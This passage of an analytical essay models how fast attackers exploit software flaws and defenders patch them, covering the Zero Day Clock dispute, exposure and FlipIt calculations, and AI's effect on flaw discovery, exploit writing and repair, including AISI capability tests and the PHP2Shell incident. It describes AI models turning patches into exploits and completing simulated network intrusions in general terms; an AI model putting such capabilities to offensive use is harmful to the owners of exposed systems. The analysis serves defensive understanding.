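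A first attack also differs from a wave of attacks. Help Net Security's article on the 22 seconds describes a 2025 case involving SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. At least two groups exploited a flaw as a zero-day, and three more began exploiting it after the patches came out in late July. The time-to-exploit was negative, but a customer who installed the patch at once would still have been protected against the three later groups. For this reason, Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) counts mass compromises separately. In 2023, more of these began with zero-days than with n-days, for the second time in three years. A fast patch therefore often prevents the later attacks, but some of the largest waves begin before a patch exists.

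"Zero-day" doesn't have a fixed meaning. According to Fortra, a security company, the term originally meant an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability, but people later applied it to any flaw disclosed without a patch. A count that uses the later definition can include flaws that nobody has exploited.

Many break-ins have nothing to do with a missing patch. Exploited vulnerabilities were the first way in for 31 per cent of breaches in Verizon's data and 32 per cent of intrusions in Mandiant's. Passwords, phishing and other methods account for the rest. The 22 seconds in the Help Net Security headline is also a median, but it measures how long one criminal group takes to hand over access to another after a break-in, not how quickly anyone exploited a flaw.

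### The dispute over the Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website endorsed by well-known security figures such as Bruce Schneier and Jeff Moss, tracks time-to-exploit. According to the blogger Jericho's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), the site's central claim is that this time fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, based on about 3,500 pairs of CVE entries and exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI on software security* reports that the site predicts the time will shrink to one minute.

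Jericho likes the project but thinks its chart mostly shows a skew in the data. The site gives two definitions of time-to-exploit, with different start and end dates. One runs from the CVE entry to confirmed exploitation, and the other from public disclosure to the moment an exploit is available. A CVE entry can appear long after a flaw is public. For example, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail was disclosed in 1983 but is numbered CVE-1999-0145. If attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure but before its CVE entry, the Clock will wrongly count it as a zero-day. This may be why it shows 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, has 89.

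Data for the early years are also sparse. Hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, so researchers had to match many attacks to CVE entries afterwards. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities still differ between catalogues. In March 2026 CISA listed 1,536 and VulnCheck 4,621, while VulnDB listed 6,810, including more than 800 without a CVE number. Jericho, who has a professional interest in VulnDB, concedes that the suspected skew is nearly impossible to prove without the Clock's raw data.

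The forecast is especially sensitive to the early data. An early version of Zero Day Clock fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians,

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b(year − 2018)),

where TTE is the time-to-exploit, a is its value in 2018 and b sets how fast it falls. A curve of this form that drops from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years halves every 11 months. If the true figure for 2018 was a tenth as long, it halves only every 17 months, and any forecast based on it moves years into the future.

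A trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes at both ends, can be negative even when most of the values are positive. In the list of ten flaws above, removing the highest and lowest values leaves a mean of about −1 day, although attackers exploited seven of the ten after the patch. StackHawk is therefore wrong to defend the Clock by arguing that its trimmed mean could go negative only if attackers had exploited most flaws before disclosure day.

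StackHawk also admits that exploitation in recent years looks faster than it is, because attacks that haven't happened yet can't be counted. It says this can only pull the average towards zero, but it can also pull the average below zero. Suppose attackers exploit four of this year's flaws ten days before disclosure and another six 400 days after it. The mean will eventually be 236 days, but a calculation at the end of this year will include only the first four flaws and give −10 days.

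Tracking every group of flaws for the same length of time reduces this problem. VulnCheck, whose data the Clock uses, grouped flaws by the half-year in which their CVE entries appeared and counted those that attackers exploited within 31 days. There were roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of CVE entries had grown by 45 per cent in six months, so a new flaw had become less likely to be exploited in its first month. Evidence of exploitation often turns up late, so the latest count will probably rise, but a collapse of the kind the Clock describes should have been visible in it.

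Mandiant's series supports StackHawk's broader point that attackers have become faster since 2018, but not a fall from years to days, because the series starts at 63 days.

### Where the comparison with biology holds

Each attack attempt, like each generation, is a chance for a working variant to appear, so the formula for the supply of useful mutants can be adapted to attacks. Suppose 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a day to exploit a flaw they know little about, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. They can expect 0.05 successes a day, or a wait of 20 days. Doubling the number of daily attempts would halve the wait, just as doubling the number of generations did for the worms.

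But attackers learn from failed attempts, and a patch shows them where the flaw was. If this raises their chance of success to one in 1,000, the wait falls from 20 days to less than 5 hours at the same rate of attempts. A patch can therefore speed up the attackers, whereas a snail that evolves resistance does not help the worms in this way. Comparing generation times would miss this effect.

Sharing exploit code resembles migration. An attacker who can't write an exploit can download someone else's, just as a pond's parasites can gain a useful type from the next pond. The benefit doesn't fade as exploits spread and attackers become more alike, because an exploit works wherever people run the same unpatched program. But the more widely attackers use an exploit, the sooner somebody is likely to notice it and tell the vendor, so a group with a valuable zero-day has good reason to keep it to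 itself.

The comparison is weakest for patches. A vendor's programmers design the patch, so they don't have to wait for a lucky mutation. They can design it once and copy it to every system in the world, whereas resistance in the invented snails took 20 generations to spread from one in a million to half the population. CRISPR is a closer parallel, since a bacterium copies its spacer from the phage that attacked it. But the bacterium passes the spacer to its own descendants, while a vendor can send a patch to machines unrelated to the one where the flaw was found.

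In practice, most of the time goes into installing the patch rather than copying it. By Qualys's count, defenders had fixed more than half of the instances by the 28th day after CISA's listing, but the last 9 per cent had no prospect of a fix. Those machines are like hosts that have stopped evolving. In the CRISPR experiment, phages from the first day could infect none of the bacteria from the ninth. Old software exploits, by contrast, keep working as long as some machines stay unpatched, and it can still be worthwhile to write a new exploit for an old flaw. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count for early 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years before anyone saw them used in an attack.

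## Calculating what a difference in speed is worth

Mandiant found that the mean time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Attackers became more than twelve times as fast, but defenders' losses did not grow by the same factor, because those losses depend on how many machines still lacked the patch when the attacks began.

### Days of exposure

Suppose that the share of machines without a patch halves every h days, so that 2^(−t/h) of them are still unpatched after t days. If attackers have a working exploit from day A onwards, the mean exposure window per machine is the sum of the unpatched shares on all the days after A:

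exposure = ∫ 2^(−t/h) dt from A to ∞ = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−A/h).

Machines that get the patch before day A count as zero. The table uses Verizon's median of 43 days for h, and then half of that:

| Exploit appears | Exposure if h = 43 days | Exposure if h = 21.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 22 days | 4 days |
| 5 days after | 57 days | 26 days |
| 12 hours after | 62 days | 31 days |

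When attackers cut their time from 63 days to 5, they added 35 days of exposure. Another tenfold increase in speed, from 5 days to 12 hours, adds fewer than 5 days, because hardly anyone has installed the patch by day 5. Once attackers move much faster than users install patches, they gain little from getting even faster.

Defenders, on the other hand, can still gain a lot by patching faster. If the exploit appears after 12 hours, patching twice as fast (halving h) removes 31 days of exposure, which is half the total. When attackers took 63 days, it would have removed only 18 days, though that was four-fifths of the total.

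If attackers exploit the flaw before the patch exists, A is negative and the formula no longer applies. Every machine is then exposed for the whole time until the patch comes out, and the exposure is

|A| + h / ln 2.

For Mandiant's latest mean of −7 days, this gives 69 days. Faster installation can shorten 62 of those days but not the first 7.

Putting a mean into these formulas is risky. The ten invented flaws in the previous section also had a mean of −7 days. Calculated flaw by flaw, their mean exposure is 72 days, close to 69. But 20 of those days come before the patch, almost three times the 7 calculated from the mean.

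The 43 days are also only an illustration, because Verizon's median for complete repairs is not a half-life. Published half-lives vary widely. Qualys' *Laws 2.0 Declared* (2009) gives 30 days for critical flaws across all industries, with 21 days for service companies and 51 for manufacturers. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives 159 days for all flaws at more than 500 firms. With an exploit on day 5, the mean exposure would be 26 days for service companies, 69 for manufacturers and 224 for Empirical Security's firms.

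The half-life also gets longer as patching goes on. In more recent figures from Qualys, 85 per cent of vulnerable machines were unpatched at disclosure, 33 per cent after 21 days and 12 per cent after 90 days. The share halved about every 15 days for the first three weeks and about every 47 days after that, presumably because people patch the easy machines first.

Some machines never get the patch, and they can add more to the average exposure time than all the others combined. If 9 per cent of machines, the long-run share in Abbasi's figures, stay exposed for three years until somebody replaces them, they add 99 days to the average for all machines, and halving the half-life of the rest would not reduce that amount.

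Exposure is also measured in days, not attacks. Faster attackers can make more attempts in a day, but how much this helps them depends on how different the attempts are. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that defences that stop a technique once typically stop it every time. If an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, a thousand copies of it still have about a 1-in-1,000 chance between them, while a thousand independent attempts, each with the same odds, have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

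Automation can make attacks cheaper as well as faster, which makes more targets worth attacking. In the cost model of *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an attack is profitable if its chance of success times the value of the target exceeds its cost. If an attack costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $100, the threshold falls to $10,000. The owners of the newly profitable targets may have been just as slow to patch before, but came to no harm because attacking them would have lost money.

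### Contests that start again after every move

A patch closes a flaw for good, but some contests never settle. For example, an attacker steals a password, the owner resets it, and the attacker steals the new one. *FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, describes a game of this kind, in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take it at any time by making a move, but each move lowers the player's score, and neither player sees the other's moves.

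In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals and picks the time of its first move at random. Let the faster side move every f days and the slower side every s days. The slower side's share of the time follows in three steps:

1. Between two moves of the faster side there are f days. The slower side moves at most once in that period, and the chance that it does is f/s.
2. If it does move, it is equally likely to do so at any point in the period. On average it therefore keeps the resource for f/2 days, until the faster side takes it back.
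3. So out of every f days, the slower side holds the resource for (f/s) × (f/2) days on average, which is a share of f/(2s).

If the defender moves every 5 days and the attacker every 30, the attacker holds the resource for 5/60 of the time, or 8.3 per cent. If both become ten times as fast, the intervals are half a day and 3 days, and the share is still 8.3 per cent because it depends only on the ratio of the intervals. If the attacker alone becomes ten times as fast, he moves every 3 days against the defender's 5 and holds the resource for 70 per cent of the time.

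As with exposure, the side that is already much faster gains little from more speed. A defender who goes from 5 days to 2.5 raises her share from 92 to 96 per cent.

The harm can change greatly even when the attacker's share of time in control stays the same. Suppose he needs a full day in control of a server to find and copy anything valuable. At the original speeds, 80 per cent of his takeovers last that long. When both sides are ten times as fast, the defender regains control within half a day, so none of them do. But if the attacker needs only a minute, he can steal something in nearly every takeover, and at the faster speeds he makes one every 3 days instead of every 30.

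The costs limit how fast each side should move. A takeover gives the attacker control for an average of at most half the time between the defender's moves. If each takeover costs him as much as 3 days of control are worth, he loses by attacking any defender who moves more often than every 6 days, so his best choice is to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their own moves inexpensive, for example by running servers as virtual machines that are easy to rebuild from a clean copy.

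They also calculate the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its speed. Suppose each move sets the defender back as much as losing 1 day of control, and the attacker as much as losing 3. The defender then moves every 6 days and the attacker every 18, which gives the attacker control 17 per cent of the time. If automation cut both losses to a tenth, both sides would move ten times as often and the attacker would still have control 17 per cent of the time. If the loss per move were the same for both, each side would hold the resource half the time, and its moves would use up everything it gained from holding it.

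Information can matter more than speed in this game. If the attacker finds out when the defender last moved, he can move right after her each time. He then controls the resource almost all the time, even though both move every 5 days. A company that patches on the same day each month gives attackers the information they need to do this. A defender can prevent it by moving at random intervals, chosen so that the time since her last move doesn't help predict the next one.

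FlipIt fits password resets and server rebuilds better than patches, because every move in it succeeds and none has a lasting effect. It also has only one resource. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends it to several, since attackers of real systems can choose among targets. Having more targets helps the attacker a lot if controlling any one of them is enough. For example, an attacker who holds each of ten servers 8.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, holds at least one of them 58 per cent of the time.

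### When automation speeds up only some stages

Suppose a defence takes 60 days: 10 to find a flaw, 10 to write the patch, 10 to test it and 30 to install it. Automation makes finding and writing ten times as fast. The defence now takes

1 + 1 + 10 + 30 = 42 days.

Two of the four stages are ten times as fast, but the whole process is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if those two stages took no time, the whole process would still take 40 days. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Halving the installation time would save 15 days, nearly as much as the 18 days saved in the two faster stages.

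Suppose that attackers automate all of a 20-day attack, cutting it to 2 days, and that defenders remain 40 days slower. Defenders would then take 42 days instead of 60, but that would be 21 times as long as attackers take, up from 3 times. In a contest like FlipIt, where the outcome depends on the ratio of the two times, the defenders' share would fall from 17 to 2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the later stages take as long as before, but speeding up the early stages can slow the later ones. If a team can test 10 patches a month and automated tools start delivering 30, the queue grows by 20 a month and each new patch waits longer than the last.

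In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did a similar calculation with measured delays. They fitted a curve to each of three stages: writing the patch, installing it, and writing the exploit. Installation was the slowest, with half of the machines patched about 100 days after the patch came out. They then multiplied the share of machines still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. The result peaks at 41 per cent of machines 55 days after disclosure and falls to 8.5 per cent after a year.

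Changing one or two stages in their equations gives the following shares at day 100:

| Change | Exploitable machines at day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Instant patch writing | 31% |
| Instant exploit writing | 60% |
| Both instant | 50% |
| Installation five times as fast | 10% |
| Instant exploit writing and installation five times as fast | 15% |

If both sides automate their writing completely, defenders end up worse off than they started, because their patches still have to wait for installation. Defenders who install five times as fast are better off than today even against instant exploits. (In a shorter brief with the same title, Lohn and Jackson write that this faster installation would reduce exposure at day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible. Their equations give a fall of about 75 per cent, to a quarter of the original level.)

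These results apply only to the minority of flaws that have no patch on the day of disclosure. The other 78 per cent already have one, so writing patches faster would help even less overall than the table suggests. The model also treats the stages as independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to fix. The exploit times come from studies published in 2017 and 2018, in which attackers took about 50 days to produce exploits for half of the flaws. The rows with instant exploits probably describe today's attackers better.

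### Whether the flaws run out

So far, speed has only changed how soon each side deals with a given flaw. It also changes how many flaws each side finds, and because of this, speeding up both sides equally can help one of them.

Some researchers had expected it to help attackers. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would mean that defenders who look harder hardly reduce the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this holds only up to a point. In their model, a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If attackers make enough effort to find A flaws and defenders enough to find D, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

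S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so attackers benefit when both search harder. Past the halfway point, defenders have found most of what attackers find, so more searching by both sides helps defenders. Once defenders have found every flaw, attackers have none left, even if they search twice as hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front that large armies can fill.

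They also consider the case where the two sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because both use similar automated tools. This favours defenders. At the extreme, two sides that put in equal effort find exactly the same flaws, so attackers never know of a flaw that defenders haven't also found.

The turning point exists only because the number of flaws is fixed. Lohn and Jackson's model of the search for flaws has no such limit. The number found per week falls over time as

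R = C × t^(−α),

where C is the initial rate, t is the time in weeks and α sets how quickly finding the next flaw becomes harder. If α is greater than 1, the search runs dry. They estimate α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs until it crashes. With their figures for one such tool (C = 85.5 and α = 3), it finds about 43 flaws in total, 40 of them within four weeks. For people who report flaws in return for a reward, α is about 0.4 and C about 6. They find 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years, and show no sign of stopping.

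Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools which only search faster would help defenders, who can run them before releasing the program and leave attackers little to find. Tools that keep finding new kinds of flaws could do more harm than good, because the supply never ends and every flaw needs another patch. They acknowledge that no real program has infinitely many flaws, so the two models disagree mainly about how close defenders are to running out of flaws to find. If automated tools can find nearly all the flaws in a program, defenders can reach Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point, and the tools that find new kinds of flaws would get them there.

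Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year, and attackers and defenders each take two years on average to find each flaw. Attackers find 50 a year first and can use each one for another two years on average before defenders find it too, so they have about 100 usable flaws at any time. If both sides search ten times as fast, attackers still find 50 a year first, but each one lasts only about ten weeks on average, so they have about 10 at a time. An equal gain in speed therefore helps defenders in this case.

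This assumes that a flaw becomes useless as soon as defenders find it. If half of the unpatched machines install the fix every 43 days, the flaw stays usable for another 62 days on the average machine. The total then falls from 792 days to 135, a sixfold improvement instead of a tenfold one, and installation accounts for nearly half of the 135 days.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, in which both sides put in all their effort at once. They suspect several rounds would not change the pattern, but they have not studied this in depth.

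### Programs that evolve against each other

Computer simulations can run many rounds. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and are written to crash each other. Each round evolved a new program to beat those from earlier rounds. The model proposed changes to the programs, and those that survived longest and eliminated the most opponents were kept for further changes.

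Programs evolved against a single opponent were narrow specialists. The researchers evolved one against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96 per cent of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28 per cent. When programs evolved against a changing set of opponents instead, more rounds made them better against human programs they had not faced before.

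The researchers also counted cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No program in a cycle is ahead of all the others, as in the fluctuating contests between hosts and parasites. When each new program had to beat its ten most recent predecessors instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent. A side that adapts quickly but only to its latest opponent may therefore lose to an older one, and some of its adaptation only recovers abilities it once had.

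The experiment does not show what a difference in speed is worth, because only the newest program evolves while the older ones stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve at the same time, which would be closer to real computer security. Researchers could then test relative speed by allowing one group of programs more changes per round than another and comparing their results.

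## How AI changes the time to find, exploit and fix flaws

AI has sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and it knew of patches for only 629. Attackers can use similar models to look for flaws and write exploits. AI's effect on the contest therefore depends on which stages it shortens and which side those stages were slowing.

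### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

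Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as high or critical. If the rest are like the ones they checked, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical flaws.

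Maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws both had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic's update includes no similar check of the partners' 10,000 flaws, so that figure may also shrink when somebody reviews it.

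In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem", because outsiders have to take the results on trust. Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. As a compromise, for many findings it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details, so that anyone can later check that it didn't alter them. A hash can't show that a flaw is real, so until Anthropic releases the details, the best evidence is the sample of findings that outside firms checked.

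Finding flaws faster helps defenders most before a program's release, when nobody is running the code yet. In 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. The developers fixed the flaw the same day. In software that people already use, defenders have to write and install a patch, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can start on an exploit at once.

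The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how quickly models are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. It gives them a set of tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

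In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether this is the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, which puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

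AISI's tests may understate what the models can do. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and the models do better with more. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can no longer be used to measure its limit. The times for human experts are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

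But the tests also leave out defenders. In AISI's longer simulations, a model starts inside a small company network and has to carry out an attack of many steps. Mythos Preview completed one such attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. We can't tell from these results how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

### Why flaws stay secret for less time

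A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and allows up to 90 days for a patch before publishing. This protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. The security analyst Himanshu Anand argues that researchers can no longer safely assume this (The Decoder, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). In April 2026 he told a vendor about a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

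Eleven reports in six weeks is about one every four days. Suppose that one finder in 20 uses the flaw or sells it instead of reporting it. Such a finder then turns up every 80 days on average, and the chance that at least one does so within t days is

1 − e^(−t/80).

Over 90 days the chance is 68 per cent. If someone new found the flaw only once a year, it would be about 1 per cent. Waiting 90 days was therefore a reasonable risk when few people found flaws, but it is a poor one for a flaw like the store's. Cutting the wait to 5 days would reduce the chance to 6 per cent, if the vendor could write a patch that quickly.

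The store is probably an extreme case, and Anand chose it to make his point. Other evidence of rediscovery is more modest. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expects more such cases the longer Anthropic waits to report its findings.

The formula also assumes that people find the flaw independently of each other, which is often wrong. Anand quotes someone who handles bug reports as saying that after one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, waves of almost identical reports arrive within days. People who use similar tools at about the same time are likely to look in the same places. A flaw may then stay secret for much less time than the average would suggest.

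Something like this may have happened with Linux in the spring of 2026. In late April a team called Xint Code published a serious flaw, Copy Fail, that it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another, Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, so they could prepare patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

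At the store's rate of discovery, a harmful finder would break a five-day embargo only about one time in 17. One case isn't enough to refute that estimate, but the publicity around Copy Fail may well have led many people to search Linux for flaws in the same week. If so, embargoes would be least reliable just after a major discovery, when vendors most need them.

If defenders using AI now find flaws that attackers have kept secret, attackers will also lose exploits they had expected to use for years. The exploits in RAND's collection lasted an average of 6.9 years. Rescorla's argument that defenders' searches hardly reduce attackers' supply of flaws depended on rediscovery being rare, so it becomes weaker as rediscovery becomes more common. But attackers lose an exploit only when users get the patch, so rediscovery mostly helps attackers if nobody fixes the flaw.

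### From patch to exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but they still have to work out how to exploit it. To test how long this takes with AI, Anand used a language model to compare the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after several security patches. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced people days.

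This shows what an expert can now do. Anand has worked in security for more than ten years, and his team reached the final of a leading hacking competition three times in a row. A beginner with the same model might take much longer or fail. He also tried it on only one product. His result is still plausible, because models in AISI's tests exploit flaws that would take experts hours.

The gain for attackers is smaller than the change from days to minutes suggests, because few users install a patch in its first days anyway. Users who do lose the most, because they used to be safe.

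### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026 two critical flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, caused a worldwide rush to install patches. Several companies recorded the attacks as they happened, so it is possible to check how fast the attackers really were:

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
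|---|---|
| August | Researchers find the two flaws |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | The security company Calif publishes a video of a working exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | The web-services company Fastly records the first tool named after the flaws |
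| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard releases software that contains the fix, too early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's planned release time for the patches |
| 30 October | Start of the attacks on security equipment made by Check Point |

Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the times for 20 and 21 October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports the attempt on the 17th.

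The first known attempt came four days before the patch, so the time-to-exploit was minus four days. But Amazon's researchers couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the head of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said there was no reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true, since an attempt on a decoy doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke into a real system.

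The first successful attacks may have come much later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the campaign to install backdoors in Check Point's equipment to 30 October. If those were the first break-ins, the time-to-exploit was nine days after the patch instead of four days before it. For the same flaws, a database that counts break-ins would then give a time-to-exploit 13 days longer than one that counts attempts.

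The number of attempts is also a poor guide to harm. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure and eventually millions. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from tools named after PHP2Shell was labeled as defensive by its senders. Three weeks after the patch, there were reports of millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

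AI may have contributed to this gap between attempts and break-ins. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), the security researcher Yotam Perkal says that many of the exploits circulating online were "vibe coded", meaning that people had AI write them. Although AI had made the exploits quick to produce, most didn't work reliably on real systems, because a common protection places code at unpredictable locations in memory. Perkal expected the exploits to improve. By mid-November, suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to get into a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

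Accounts differ on how much AI did to find the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery. A consultant told ITPro that the researchers used an AI model, but that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. The consultant's account fits better with the fact that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024. On that account, people had the idea and used AI to help show that a known weakness was dangerous.

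The early start of the attacks also doesn't show that AI made them faster. The attackers had a leaked video and a fix that came out more than six hours early, and both would have helped them without AI. The attempt on 17 October came before those leaks. It could have resulted from an earlier leak or from independent discovery, but nobody has published evidence for either.

### How much of the acceleration AI can explain

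Mandiant's mean time from patch to first exploitation fell by 70 days, from 63 days in 2018–19 to −7 days in 2025. People often attribute this to AI, but most of the fall came too early:

| Period | Fall in the mean | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 to 2021–22 | 31 days | 44% |
| 2021–22 to 2023 | 27 days | 39% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 12 days | 17% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it and the models that followed can't explain the first 31 days of the reduction. They are unlikely to explain much of the next 27 either. Lyptus found that the best models of February 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. If that task length doubled every 5.7 months, the best models at the end of 2023 would have managed tasks of about nine minutes. The exploits in RAND's collection took a median of 22 days to write. A 2023 model could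 have helped an attacker with small parts of this work, but probably not enough to cut the average time by four weeks.

That leaves at most 12 of the 70 days, and AI may not have caused all of those. The difference between 5 and −7 days is small given how rough the dates are. Exploits made from patches can't push the mean below zero, however quickly AI writes them. AI could have helped attackers find more zero-days, but attackers were already exploiting more zero-days than n-days in Mandiant's study of 2023.

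These shares depend on Mandiant's exclusion of 15 outliers from its 2023 mean. Including them would have raised the mean from 5 days to 47 and moved more of the fall to 2024 and 2025. But the outliers were flaws that attackers took a very long time to exploit, and faster exploit writing in 2024 probably wouldn't explain their absence.

AI had also not clearly changed the overall figures by mid-2026. VulnCheck's count of new flaws that attackers exploited within a month was about the same in the first half of that year as before, although the Linux attacks and Anand's 30-minute exploit date from about this time. Individual cases can show what has become possible well before many attackers do it. It would therefore be a mistake to credit AI with the earlier fall, or to infer from the past that AI will have little effect.

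### Writing patches

The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had to build systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help (*SoK*, 2026). For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in these programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

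Published percentages for the final vary because DARPA first said that it had planted 70 flaws, then corrected the total to 63. Early reports such as CyberScoop's use the first total and state that the systems found 77 per cent of the flaws and patched 61 per cent. The corrected figures are 86 and 68 per cent. DARPA's announcement wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. It is the share of all planted flaws that they patched (43 of 63), and the share of identified flaws is 80 per cent.

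Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports this figure alongside a US health research official's statement that patching takes an average of 491 days in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The figures aren't directly comparable because the 45 minutes cover only producing a patch, while a hospital that needs 491 days probably spends most of that time getting the patch onto machines it can't easily switch off.

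A fairer comparison is with a programmer. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives 6 to 40 hours of engineering effort per vulnerability, so the systems were 8 to 53 times as fast. Even this may overstate their speed, because their average time includes only the patches they produced.

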